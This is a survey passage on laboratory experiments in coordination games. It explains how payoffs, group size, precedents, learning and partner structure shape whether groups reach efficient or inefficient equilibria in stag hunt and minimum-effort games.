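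They suspected that sixteen games at once were too much to think about, so they tried single games with five actions instead of two. Behaviour hardly changed, which counts against that explanation, at least for complexity of that sort. However, people were more likely to hunt stag in a game when the neighbouring games on the screen had larger basins. This spillover was clear in the first round but statistically uncertain by the last. It suggests that people don't treat each payoff table in isolation, but it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

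### The penalty for a wrong reply

The basin depends on the ratio of two losses, so it ignores how big they are. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether size matters in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001). They used three games in which stag is worth choosing only if the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least 80%, the same threshold as in 1992. In all three, joint stag paid 45 and a lone stag hunter got 0. The hare payoffs differed:

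| Hare against a stag hunter | Joint hare | Loss from a wrong reply to stag | Loss from a wrong reply to hare | Stag hunters in round 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 44% |

Each game had 64 subjects in eight groups, who played 75 rounds with randomly changing partners. Across the three games, 63% of subjects chose stag in the first round. This was below the 80% threshold, so hare was the better reply in every game, and any theory based only on the threshold predicts the same shift toward hare in all three. The shift was nearly complete where choosing the worse reply greatly reduced a subject's payoff, and much weaker where the loss was small.

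Battalio and his co-authors called the difference in payoff between the better and the worse reply the optimisation premium. In symbols, if a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag's expected advantage over hare is

*D* = (sum of the two losses) × (*p* − 0.8).

The sums are 50, 25 and 15. With *p* at 0.63, hare is better by 8.5 points in the first game, 4.25 in the second and about 2.5 in the third. People who always picked the better action would hunt hare in each. Real people respond more reliably when more is at stake, and the logit response formula describes this:

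probability of choosing stag = 1 / (1 + e^(−*sD*)),

where *s* measures sensitivity to money. If *s* is 0, people toss a coin. If *s* is very large, they always choose the better action. With an illustrative *s* of 0.1 per point, players who expect 63% of others to hunt stag would themselves hunt stag 30%, 40% and 44% of the time in the three games.

People then expect these lower rates, which lowers the rates further, until the expected share of stag hunters matches the share who choose stag. For *s* = 0.1, this happens at 2%, 17% and 33%, compared with the 5%, 25% and 44% that Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck observed. Fitting one number to three results is a weak test of the formula, but the formula does explain how games with the same threshold can produce such different behaviour.

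It also offers a reason for the odd pair in the Brown experiment. In the bottom-left game, a subject who replies wrongly loses only 5 points if the partner hunts stag and 20 if the partner hunts hare, the smallest losses in the table. With so little to lose from a wrong reply, half the subjects still hunted stag at the end. In the game with a basin of 0.53, the losses were 45 and 40, so subjects had a stronger reason to match what they expected their partners to do.

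The 2001 design is hard to interpret because the gain from joint stag changed along with the cost of a wrong reply. Where wrong replies were expensive, joint hare paid 40 and joint stag 45, a gain of only 5. In the third game, where wrong replies were cheap, joint hare paid 12, so the gain was 33. People may have kept choosing stag in that game because they had much more to gain from it.

Kendall tested two stag hunt games in 2022 that have the same basin and the same optimisation premium. In the first round, 64% of subjects chose stag in one game and 81% in the other. By round 75, the rates were 50% and 88%. In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) attributes the gap to the larger difference between the two equilibrium payoffs in the second game. From data on 33 games in ten experiments, Silva concludes that a measure combining the appeal of stag's payoff with its risk predicts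 choices better than the basin or the premium does. The idea is sensible, but Silva designed the measure already knowing how the older ones had failed.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Playing safe in coordination games* (2003), Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues changed either the risk or the payoff advantage of the efficient equilibrium while holding the other constant. According to Heinemann and colleagues, behaviour changed with the risk but not with the payoff advantage. Yet subjects also chose the payoff-dominant action more often than not, which Schmidt and colleagues took as support for Harsanyi and Selten's original view.

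Schmidt and co-authors' sessions lasted only eight rounds. In the second of Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck's games, 70% of subjects hunted stag in round 1 and 55% in round 8, so an eight-round version would also have found that most people chose the efficient action. By round 75, only a quarter did. Results from short experiments reflect people's initial hopes as much as where a group ends up. This is less of a problem for Schmidt and co-authors' finding that risk affected choices than for their finding about how often people chose the efficient action overall, because the first finding compares games of equal length.

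### When efficient play wins

Duration does not explain everything, because one long experiment, published by Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio in 2000, had the opposite result. Their subjects played 75 stag hunts in a row. In each game, the safe action paid an amount drawn at random from 1 to 369, whatever the other player chose. The efficient action paid 370 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. The experimenters also added a random constant to all the payoffs in each round and shuffled which action came first on the screen, so subjects could not rely on repeating the previous round's choice of row. They needed a general rule, such as playing safe or going for the biggest joint payoff.

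Stag is risk-dominant in these games when the safe action pays less than 185 (half of 370), which happens in about half of the draws. A group following risk dominance would switch between actions as the safe payoff changed. Where a convention emerged, groups instead chose the efficient action whatever the safe one paid.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with twelve groups of eight and the same sequence of games. They counted a group as having a convention if at least 80% of its choices in the last fifteen rounds fitted one principle. Eight groups met this standard for payoff dominance, and a ninth just missed it with 79%. No group converged on risk dominance or on playing safe. In four groups, essentially every choice in those rounds was efficient, although hare was risk-dominant in eight of the fifteen games.

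Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, call this level of coordination anomalously high, which is fair given the rest of the literature. One plausible explanation is that subjects learned to play efficiently in the easy games and continued to do so in the hard ones. At the start, between 75% and 93% of choices in Cooper and Van Huyck's groups were efficient. Because payoffs varied so widely, subjects often met games in which those rates were well above the level needed to make stag the better choice, and so saw the efficient action succeed. If they learned a general rule instead of an answer to one particular game, they would have applied it in games where choosing stag required more confidence in the other players.

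But the sixteen-game experiment at Brown also mixed easy and hard games, with stag risk-dominant in half of them, and people mostly chose hare in the hard ones. Its design differed from Rankin's in several ways. The Brown subjects saw all their games side by side, in the same arrangement every round, which made it easy to sort them into games worth the risk and games that weren't. They also never met a partner twice, while Rankin's subjects kept meeting the same seven people. None of the experiments compared here varied these features one at a time, so how efficient conventions arise in changing games is still not fully understood.

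The rule also has limits. According to Cooper, the 2017 study grew out of a five-dollar bet with Van Huyck, who expected people trained on changing stag hunts to keep playing efficiently in a minimum-effort game with groups of eight. They ran one session with two groups. Both learned to hunt stag, then quickly fell to the safe equilibrium in the new game. Cooper attributes this to group size. If each person follows the efficient rule with probability 80%, all seven others will do so only 21% of the time.

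### Effort costs and the one-over-*n* threshold

Risk dominance compares two actions for two players. For larger groups with many possible effort levels, Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt worked out a generalisation in 2001. They wrote the minimum-effort game in a simpler form, in which a player's payoff is

(lowest effort in the group) − *c* × (own effort),

and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as *c* is between 0 and 1, however many players there are. So the Nash equilibria alone give no reason to expect high effort when it is cheap or the group is small.

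Their solution uses a potential function, which is a single formula that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. For this game it is

*V* = (lowest effort) − *c* × (sum of everyone's efforts).

When one player changes effort, *V* and that player's payoff change by the same amount, because only the minimum and that player's cost can change in both. A player who changes effort to earn more therefore also raises *V*, even without caring about it. When all *n* players choose the same effort *e*, *V* = *e* − *nce* = (1 − *nc*)*e*. This is highest at maximum effort when *c* is less than 1/*n*, and at minimum effort when *c* is greater than 1/*n*. For two players, the threshold is one half, the same as for risk dominance.

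A hill can have many local peaks, and each common effort level is one of them, so a further argument has to explain why players would find the highest. Anderson, Goeree and Holt get it from noisy choices of the logit kind. Let *F*(*e*) be the share of people who choose effort *e* or less, and *f*(*e*) the density of choices at *e*. Raising effort slightly from *e* raises the minimum only if all *n* − 1 others are above *e*, which has probability (1 − *F*)^(*n*−1), and it always costs *c*. In the noisy equilibrium, the slope of the density satisfies

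*μf*′(*e*) = *f*(*e*) × [(1 − *F*(*e*))^(*n*−1) − *c*],

where *μ* is the amount of noise. Choices become denser as effort rises wherever extra effort pays, and thinner wherever it does not.

Adding up both sides from the lowest possible effort to the highest gives the 1/*n* rule. On the left, the total is *μ* times the difference between the density at the top and the density at the bottom. On the right, the probabilities add up to 1/*n* and the costs to *c*. So

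density at the top − density at the bottom = (1/*n* − *c*) / *μ*.

People tend to choose high effort when *c* is below 1/*n* and low effort when it is above. This tendency is stronger when there is less noise. With noise, the theory predicts that the distribution of efforts shifts gradually as costs change, even near the threshold.

Carlsson and van Damme's approach gives the same number. In the version Heinemann and colleagues use for finite groups, a player who needs all *n* members to join should take the risk only if its cost is less than 1/*n* of the reward.

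In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's 1990 experiment, each level of effort cost a player half of what each level of the minimum earned, so *c* was 0.5. This is far above the threshold of about 0.07 for groups of 14 to 16, so the theory predicts low effort. When effort is free, *c* is zero and the theory predicts high effort. People behaved as predicted in both cases. For pairs, *nc* was exactly 1, so the theory favours neither high nor low effort, which fits the drift among pairs with changing partners. The theory is not meant for fixed pairs.

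This after-the-fact agreement is only mildly impressive, because the large-group parameters were so extreme. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, suggest that this may be why the 1990 results swung so sharply. They designed their own experiment around the threshold. Pairs of University of Virginia students, with partners redrawn at random for ten rounds, chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned the smaller of the two numbers in pennies, minus the cost of their own effort. In three sessions of ten people *c* was 1/4, and in three others it was 3/4. High effort was an equilibrium at both costs.

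Average effort started near the middle of the range in all six sessions, with no significant difference in the first round between low-cost and high-cost effort. By the fifth round, a gap had appeared. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 when its cost was low and 126 when its cost was high. In those rounds, all choices in the low-cost sessions were above the midpoint of 140, and almost all in the high-cost sessions were below it. Goeree and Holt ran two further sessions of twenty rounds to check whether play was still moving towards the extremes, and found no such drift after about the seventh round.

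They also estimated the noise *μ* from the pairs' final choices and used that estimate to predict behavior in other games. In groups of three, they set *c* at 1/10 in one session and 1/2 in another, on either side of the threshold of 1/3. Effort rose in the low-cost session and fell in the high-cost one, as predicted. The high-cost session ended close to the predicted average of 129. The low-cost session ended above the predicted 154 because everybody was choosing the maximum of 170 by about the seventh round.

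Effort also fell as its cost rose when the reward depended on the median of three players' choices. Average effort in the last three rounds was 157 at a cost of 0.1, 136 and 138 in two sessions at 0.4, and 113 at 0.6. The model predicted averages of 150, 140 and 130, which put the costs in the right order but were too low at the lowest cost and too high at the highest. One might expect such errors if groups build up momentum that an equilibrium formula leaves out. Momentum also appeared in one of the high-cost two-person sessions, where effort was lower than in the other two during the first three rounds and then fell to 112, while the others ended at 131 and 135.

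These results are good evidence that cost affects effort even when it does not change the set of equilibria. They are weaker evidence for the exact threshold, *nc* = 1, because Goeree and Holt chose costs well away from it on each side. The data are also consistent with high effort becoming more common as *nc* falls, with nothing special about 1. The samples are small too. With three sessions against three, a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in twenty, and each three-person minimum-effort treatment was a single session.

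### Putting a price on strategic uncertainty

All these theories depend on what players believe about one another, which experimenters usually have to guess from their choices. Morris and Shin point out that a player's switching point gives a direct measure of these beliefs. If a player joins a risky project when the safe alternative pays less than some amount and stays out when it pays more, the two options must look equally good to that player at that amount. Suppose success pays 15 euros and failure pays nothing. A player who cares only about average earnings and switches at 6 euros must believe that success has a 40% chance.

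Heinemann and colleagues applied this idea to choices between a sure amount and an option that paid 15 euros only if enough others chose it. Their 174 subjects, in groups of four, seven or ten, got no feedback until the end, so the answers reflect first impressions rather than learning. The sure amount at which a subject switched is the game's certainty equivalent, roughly the sum the subject considers as good as playing. Among Frankfurt students who switched only once, it averaged about 9.10 euros when the option needed a third of the others, 6.50 when it needed two thirds and 4.50 when it needed all of them. They valued a die roll with a two-thirds chance of 15 euros at about 7.50.

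People thus ranked games and lotteries on one scale. Most preferred depending on a third of their group to depending on the die, and the die to depending on everyone. The fraction needed had a large effect on individual choices, but group size had no significant effect. The Frankfurt students valued the die at 7.50 euros although it was worth 10 on average, so they were somewhat risk-averse. The 30% belief that the 4.50 figure would imply without risk aversion is therefore too low.

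In the Frankfurt data, subjects who were more cautious about the die were also more cautious about other people. This is compatible with the finding that paying in lottery chances leaves stag hunting unchanged, because the lottery treatment tests whether removing risk aversion over money changes average behaviour, while the Frankfurt data compare individuals. The link between the two kinds of caution could come from a general wariness that remains when subjects are paid in lottery chances.

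Heinemann and colleagues then calculated the best reply to the other players' actual choices. In Frankfurt, the best reply for a player who cared only about average earnings was very close to Carlsson and van Damme's solution. When the risky option paid only if everyone chose it, the best reply was to choose it over at most two of the ten sure amounts in a group of four, one in a group of seven and none in a group of ten. Participants chose it over about three on average. The theory therefore predicted the best reply better than it predicted what participants did.

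The outcomes were also more predictable than the existence of two equilibria would suggest. In all the subject pools, a game that needed a third of the other players to choose the risky option succeeded at least 95% of the time when the sure alternative was 7.50 euros or less. A game that needed all of them succeeded at most 7% of the time when the alternative was 7.50 or more. Between these extremes, success depended on who was playing. With seven people, a two-thirds requirement and a sure alternative of 7.50, the estimated chance of success was 13% for students in Frankfurt, 68% for participants at a meeting of the high-IQ society Mensa in Cologne and 83% for students in Barcelona. The Barcelona sample had only 28 people, and the Cologne group played for smaller sums alongside other games, so the gaps between the places may partly reflect how the experiments were run.

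## How groups reach an inefficient equilibrium and why they stay

Payoffs and group size make some equilibria more likely than others, but groups almost never start at an equilibrium and still have to reach one. In the large groups studied in 1990, most first choices were well above the group's minimum, and much smaller groups show a similar gap. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, ran a minimum-effort game in Copenhagen with 78 groups of four. In the first round, average effort was about 5.0 and the average minimum was about 2.7.

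### From scattered choices to a common low

A group can have a low minimum even if few of its members are pessimistic. Suppose each member independently chooses 7 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise. The chance that everyone chooses 7 is 81% in a pair but only 21% in a group of fifteen. In the larger group, the most likely outcome is that exactly one person chooses 4, which happens 34% of the time.

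With the 1990 payoffs, if one cautious person chooses 4 and the other fourteen choose 7, the cautious person earns $1.00 and the others earn 70 cents each. The players learn only that the minimum was 4. Suppose the fourteen each move a quarter of the way from their last choice towards 4 every round, choosing 6.25, then about 5.7, then 5.3. (Real subjects had to choose whole numbers.) If the cautious person stays at 4, the others' choices approach 4 and everyone ends up earning $1.00 a round.

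That is a much better result than the 1990 groups got. People who move towards the minimum from above never take the group below it. For the minimum to fall, somebody has to choose less than the last minimum, perhaps because they expect the disappointed players to cut back sharply. If each member has a 10% chance of doing this in a given round, the chance that at least one does is 79% in a group of fifteen, compared with 19% in a pair. Once the minimum has dropped to 3, everybody starts moving towards 3, and somebody may undercut that too. By Crawford's count, the minimum in the large groups fell on nine of the 13 occasions when it still could. The fall ends at 1, the lowest choice available.

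### Why disagreement pulls the minimum down

Crawford built a mathematical model of this process in 1995. Each player starts with an estimate of the best effort to choose and revises it after every round:

new effort = *b* × (last group result) + (1 − *b*) × (own last effort) + personal deviation.

The group result is the figure that determines the payoffs, such as the minimum or the median. The number *b* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly players respond to the latest result. The deviations average zero, and their spread measures strategic uncertainty, since people who hear the same announcement may draw different conclusions about what the others will do next. Moving only part of the way toward the latest result can be sensible, because a player who treats each result as another draw from the same distribution should average it with what they already believed.

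If the deviations stop after the first round, the group result never changes. Everyone moves towards it without passing it, so the lowest player remains the lowest and the middle player remains in the middle. In this model, then, the minimum declines only if players keep responding differently from one another, and caution alone does not lower it.

Crawford calculates how far the disagreement pushes a group. Let *m* be the distance between the group result and average effort, measured in standard deviations. If efforts follow a bell curve, the minimum of fifteen people lies on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, so *m* is −1.74. For the minimum of four people it is −1.03, and for two people −0.56. For the median it is zero, because people above and below the middle cancel out. In each round, average effort shifts by *b* × *m* × (the spread of efforts), which adds up to

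expected final effort ≈ *a* + *b* × *m* × *S*,

where *a* is the average starting point and *S* is the sum of the spreads over all rounds.

For the large groups of 1990, Crawford estimated *a* at 5.45 and *b* at 0.25. *S* was hard to estimate but very unlikely to be below 10. The expected final effort is therefore very unlikely to exceed 5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10, or 1.10, almost the bottom of the scale. With the same *a*, *b* and *S*, groups of four would end near 2.9 and pairs near 4.0. Real pairs and groups of four might disagree less than groups of fifteen, and their effort would then fall less.

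The model also explains why play moves slowly and without a trend when players are paired with changing partners. In this case, the best reply is the population's median choice, so *m* is zero.

Crawford illustrates the process with a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived. Members dislike waiting, so each tries to arrive just as the last colleague does. Because they misjudge when others will arrive, some always end up waiting, and they come later the next time. The meetings start later and later until the members can predict one another's arrival, and by then they have settled on a start time that nobody likes. If half the members were enough to start, one latecomer would not delay the meeting.

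The same learning explains why groups stay where they end up. As players hear similar results round after round, they get better at predicting one another and the deviations shrink. Their choices converge on the latest result until they differ too little to move it in either direction. In Crawford's model, a deviation in an early round has a permanent effect on the outcome, whereas in the evolutionary models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young, mistakes never die out and a population's starting point eventually stops affecting where it ends up.

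Crawford estimated the model from the same experiments it explains, so its close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model also covers only games in which the best choice is to match the group result, which leaves out the version with free effort. Its main contribution is showing that the minimum and median games can have opposite results even if people learn the same way in both.

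### Groups that keep their first median

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, put people in groups of nine and based their payoffs on the group's median choice. In the main version, a player earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.10 × (median) − 0.05 × (distance from the median)².

If all nine players chose the same number, each earned the same amount as when everyone chose that number in the minimum game. A player lost 5 cents for choosing one step from the median and 45 cents for choosing three steps away.

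Only 15% of subjects chose 7 in the first round of this version. All six groups that played it converged to the median of their own first round, which was an inefficient equilibrium. In a second version, players earned nothing unless they matched the median exactly, and 52% of subjects chose 7 in the first round. A third version removed the reward for a higher median, so every common choice paid the same. Across the three versions, all twelve groups ended at their first-round median. Devetag and Ortmann list three later studies that found the same pattern.

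If all nine members of a group choose 4, five of them must switch to 5 together to raise the median. Each person who switches gains 10 cents a round if at least four others do the same, and loses 5 cents if not. The possible gain is twice the possible loss, but the last median gives each player a reason to expect the others to choose 4 again.

The median and minimum experiments differ in more than the rule. Devetag and Ortmann note that large deviations carry much heavier penalties in the median game, where payoffs fall as low as −$1.10 for a player who chooses 7 when the median is 1. They suspect that these visible losses discouraged extreme first choices. The median game's groups were also smaller. The comparison is therefore a weaker test of the rule than it looks.

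The twelve-out-of-twelve result probably also overstates how firmly the first round determines the outcome. In Crawford's model the median does not tend to fall, but it can still change by chance while people are learning. Crawford estimates that the first median should account for between 46% and 81% of the variation in final medians, depending on the version.

### Whether precedents are causal

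Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) concluded that groups select an equilibrium through "the historical accident of the initial median". Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, points out that the first median may not be an accident. Cautious people are likely to produce a low median in the first round, and their caution would produce another in the second even if nobody remembered the first. To find out how much the precedent itself matters, an experimenter has to assign it at random.

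In Al-Ubaydli's game, the safe action always paid $3. The risky action paid $5 if it was the group's median choice and $1 otherwise. Seven players played two rounds and learned the median after each. The experimenter then randomly removed one player, split the other six into two groups of three, and had them play a third round. In these sessions, the precedent arose naturally.

In the remaining sessions, four of the seven players were computers. The subjects knew that the computers would all choose the same randomly selected action and repeat it in the second round. Because the computers had a majority, they set the median. The three human players then played the final round without the computers, with a precedent unrelated to their own characters.

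| How the precedent arose | Efficient precedents that lasted | Safe precedents that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Computers choosing at random | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

When people created the precedent themselves, it appeared to raise the chance of an efficient outcome by 100 percentage points. When Al-Ubaydli randomised the precedent, the difference was 30 points. Precedents therefore seem to have a causal effect, but a much smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

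The evidence for the 30-point difference is weak. Al-Ubaydli reports a p-value of 8%. If precedent had no effect, all three groups that ended with the safe outcome would have come from the ten with a safe precedent about 12% of the time. The natural comparison also has a weakness, because its twelve groups of three came from only six groups of seven.

The gap probably also overstates the share due to people's characters, because the random precedent lacks information that makes ordinary precedents matter. Players learn about the people they are about to play with from a median produced by seven people, but not from one produced by four computers. A player who has seen the computers choose the safe action can reason that the other two humans may have wanted to do better. The effect of an ordinary precedent therefore probably lies somewhere between 30 and 100 points.

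The third round also made escape easier. In a group of seven, the risky action pays more on average if each of the others is at least 42% likely to choose it. In a group of three, the threshold is 29%, because one partner choosing the risky action is enough to make it the median. Seven of the ten groups with a bad random precedent escaped, while none of the six with a bad natural precedent did.

Al-Ubaydli also measured each subject's attitude to risk by having them choose between pairs of lotteries. Those who chose the risky action in the first round were on average more willing to take risks, both in the all-human sessions and in those with computers. Al-Ubaydli treats this as suggestive, because the experiment did not vary risk attitudes. In Copenhagen, risk-averse people started with lower choices and were less likely to choose above the last minimum. However, the only significant predictor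 of a group's final minimum was its members' average score on a cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. If groups that end badly differ from others at the start, in whatever trait, a group that is helped out of a bad equilibrium may well return to it.

### Longer play

The lock-in argument suggests that a group stuck in a bad equilibrium needs several members to try something better at once. More rounds give them more chances to do so, and make it easier to justify losing money early on because there is more time to earn it back.

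In 1998, Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart found that groups of eight reached the efficient equilibrium more often when they played longer. One of six groups did so after 10 rounds, three of six after 30 and five of six after 90. But Berninghaus and Ehrhart had also cut the payoffs per round, so the improvement could have come from failed attempts costing less and not from the extra time.

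Gärtner and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the stakes separately. Groups of four played 10 or 50 rounds, for stakes that were either low or five times higher. Neither change made a difference. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the efficient equilibrium, as did four of the 40 that played 50. Four of 36 groups reached it at low stakes and three of 42 at high stakes. Only two of the 40 groups that played 50 rounds rose to the efficient equilibrium from a lower level. The experiment had a more than 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one.

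People in the two experiments began in much the same way but adjusted differently. The table shows how often players at their group's minimum raised their effort in the next round, and how often players above it lowered theirs.

| Experiment | Rounds | At the minimum, then raised | Above the minimum, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berninghaus and Ehrhart | 10 | 48% | 43% |
| Berninghaus and Ehrhart | 30 | 68% | 31% |
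| Berninghaus and Ehrhart | 90 | 62% | 21% |
| Copenhagen, low stakes | 10 | 24% | 61% |
| Copenhagen, high stakes | 10 | 18% | 62% |
| Copenhagen, low stakes | 50 | 19% | 51% |
| Copenhagen, high stakes | 50 | 8% | 71% |

In the last column, players who chose 7 in a group that had already reached the efficient equilibrium count as above the minimum, and they had little reason to lower their choice. The low figure for 90 rounds is therefore partly a result of successful coordination rather than a cause of it.

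The raising column matters more, because the minimum goes up only if everyone at the minimum raises their effort at once. If all eight members of a group are stuck and each independently tries a higher effort in 62% of rounds, they all do so at once in about 2% of rounds, or roughly twice in 90 rounds. If four people each try in 19% of rounds, they all do so at once in about one round in 700. These rates are averages over both stuck and climbing groups, so the calculation is rough, but it shows why extra rounds help only people who keep experimenting. In Copenhagen, very few subjects said afterwards that they had tried to raise their effort.

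It is unclear why the German subjects experimented so much more. They could revise a choice until a time limit ran out, and if they did nothing, their previous choice stood. This made it easier to persist with a high effort, but it doesn't explain why people at the minimum raised theirs. The Copenhagen game was also harder, because each step of effort cost two thirds of what a step of the minimum earned. A player therefore had to be 67% confident that the others would match it, compared with 50% in the 1990 game. Gärtner and colleagues made the game harder on purpose, because Danish subjects had coordinated unusually well in an earlier experiment. Their study has 78 groups against 18, so it deserves more weight on whether longer play is a reliable remedy, but it is weaker evidence that the 1998 result was a fluke.

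An experiment by Leng and co-authors in 2018 let players change their effort every 0.3 seconds during a minute of play, and fixed groups played ten such minutes. They coordinated no better than groups playing in ordinary rounds. Most substantial changes came at the start of each minute, so in practice the players had about ten opportunities to adjust rather than thousands.

Fresh starts seem to weaken a precedent briefly. In Copenhagen, average effort jumped each time the experimenters formed new groups, and also when they told existing groups that ten more rounds would follow, but in both cases it fell back within a few rounds. The existing groups had the same people and rules as before (and, for the high-stakes groups, the same payoffs), so their jump is hard to explain unless a new beginning by itself made players hope that others would try again.

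### Smaller steps

Finer effort levels might help for a simpler reason. In the 1990 game, the smallest upward move cost 10 cents a round. With 101 levels over the same range instead of seven, it would cost 0.6 cents, and a group could raise its effort gradually without anybody risking much.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin's 2001 experiment with 101 levels is only partial evidence for this, even apart from its doubled number of rounds. They based payoffs on the second-lowest or fourth-lowest choice in groups of five or seven, never on the minimum. In a group of five, the fourth-lowest choice is above the median, where Crawford's model predicts an upward drift even with coarse steps. Players' first choices also responded more strongly to the rule than to group size. The gradual rise in choices in some groups therefore doesn't show that small steps would rescue a group whose payoffs depend on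 its lowest choice.

### Seeing everyone's choices

When a group is told only its minimum choice, the other members cannot see when someone chooses 7 to set an example. Announcing every choice would let them see it, and would also show people above the minimum whether they are in a small minority or whether just one person is keeping the minimum down.

Results are mixed on whether showing players the full distribution of choices helps groups coordinate. In the few 1990 sessions with full announcements, effort collapsed anyway. According to Devetag and Ortmann, showing the distribution helped in a 2001 experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart and in one by Brandts and Cooper, where groups tried to recover from failure. A 2005 experiment by Devetag did not find the benefit. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that full information helps on balance, mainly in small groups.

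It would make sense for the effect of showing everyone's choices to depend on group size. A player who sees one partner choose 7 needs only two others to do the same in a group of four, but thirteen in a group of fifteen, which will usually include someone very cautious. Full information also shows everyone who is earning the most, which in any round of the minimum game is whoever chose the lowest effort. Crawford cites simulations by the economist Alvin Roth that fit the 1990 decline much better when the simulated players learn from the most successful choice in the group as well as from their own payoffs. Players who copy the best earner copy the lowest effort, so showing everyone's choices can speed up the decline as well as prevent it.

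## Group size, partners and ties between players

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter grouped strangers, and nobody could join, leave or choose whom to depend on. Other experiments have varied the size of the group, how long partners stay together, whether players can refuse one another, and how well they know each other beforehand. Each of these can change how confident a player is that the people who affect their payoff will not choose low.

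### Size and the payoff rule

*Coordination in the Network Minimum Game* (Hoelzemann and Li, 2021) collects the average final-round effort from earlier minimum-effort experiments with effort levels from 1 to 7. Where two experiments used the same group size, the table gives both results.

| Group size | Average effort in the final round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.39 and 6.85 |
| 3 | 3.48 and 4.05 |
| 6 | 1.52 |
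| 9 | 2.06 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.74 |

Nearly all of the decline in effort happens as group size increases from two to six. In larger groups, effort is already so close to the lowest possible level that extra members can hardly reduce it further.

Larger groups sometimes coordinate well. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) cites an experiment by Engelmann and Normann in which Danish players often reached the efficient equilibrium in groups of up to six, with mixed results in groups of nine. It also cites Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, who found that five players coordinated better when each "player" was a small group making a joint decision. In the paper's own control condition, which used the 1990 payoffs, three of eight groups of eight reached effort 7 for part of the session. Those subjects played 30 rounds and could look up every member's past choices,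 which most of the 1990 subjects could not.

*Evidence on learning in coordination games* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin, 2007) reports an experiment with 101 effort levels. Unlike the earlier comparison of minimum and median games, the experiment varied group size and the payoff rule separately and kept the payoff function the same.

Crawford's learning model gives an idea of how much each change should matter. If choices follow a bell curve, *m*, the distance in standard deviations between the choice that determines payoffs and the group's average, has these values in the four conditions:

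| Group size | Second-lowest choice counts | Fourth-lowest choice counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 7 | −0.76 | 0 |

Switching the rule changes *m* by 0.76 to 0.99, while adding two members changes it by 0.26 to 0.50. The model therefore predicts that the rule will matter more than group size over this range, as it did in the players' first choices. Devetag and Ortmann quote the experimenters' remark that first-round behaviour already reflected some of what theory predicted would emerge later.

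Cooper and Van Huyck had subjects play a random sequence of games in which payoffs depended on different statistics of the players' choices, such as the minimum or the median. These subjects responded less to the payoff rule than subjects who played under the same rule throughout.

### Fixed and changing partners

Two groups of the same size can face different strategic risks if one stays together and the other does not. In 2001, Clark and Sefton compared a stag hunt between fixed partners with the same game between partners who changed every round. Devetag and Ortmann report that 60% of subjects with fixed partners chose the risky action in the first round, compared with 30% of those with changing partners. Fixed partners also mismatched less often and chose the risky action more often over the whole session.

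Clark and Sefton attributed the gap in the first round to signalling, in which a player accepts an early loss to show a partner what they intend to do. Precedent cannot explain this gap, because no earlier rounds had been played.

The payoffs of the 1992 stag hunt show why a player might give up points early on to signal a willingness to hunt stag. Suppose two people play ten rounds together and learn each other's choices, and one of them expects the other to begin with hare. That player could hunt stag for two rounds and return to hare if the partner does not follow. If the partner joins from the second round on, the player earns 9,000 points, compared with 8,000 from hunting hare throughout. If the partner never joins, the player earns 6,400. The attempt raises expected earnings if the partner's chance of joining is above about 62%. With a new partner every round, hunting stag does so only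 if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 80%.

Players with fixed partners may also expect their partner to reason the same way, which makes stag even safer. The first-round gap combines a player's own wish to signal with the expectation that the partner will signal too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Growing a group slowly

Fixed pairs usually coordinate well and large groups usually don't, so Roberto Weber (2006) tried to build a large group out of a pair. Two people first play the minimum-effort game together and establish a record of high effort. The experimenter then enlarges the group in small steps, up to twelve players, and shows the newcomers what the group has done so far. The group plays at each new size before it grows again.

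Anyone who chooses 7 in a new group of twelve has to trust eleven strangers at once. When a group that has been choosing 7 gains one member, the existing members have good reason to trust one another, and most of the remaining doubt concerns the newcomer. The newcomer has seen the group's record and knows that the others know this.

In the 1990 experiments, groups that had learned to coordinate efficiently stopped doing so when effort began to cost money and their members stayed the same. Weber's procedure keeps the cost of effort constant and changes the group's membership a little at a time.

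Riedl and colleagues report that slow growth reliably produced effort above the minimum in groups of up to nine, but rarely the highest effort. About a third of the groups sometimes reached full efficiency at a size of twelve. If a group grows from two to twelve by adding one member at a time, and each addition has a 90% chance of leaving its high effort intact, the chance that high effort survives all ten additions is 35%. A single failure can be hard to reverse because it becomes the new precedent.

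Devetag and Ortmann attribute the success of slow growth to trust that builds gradually and to newcomers who know the group's history. They also cite an earlier experiment by Knez and Camerer as a contrary case. The evidence that precedents can pass to new people is therefore stronger than the evidence that slow growth reliably makes large groups efficient.

### Choosing one's partners

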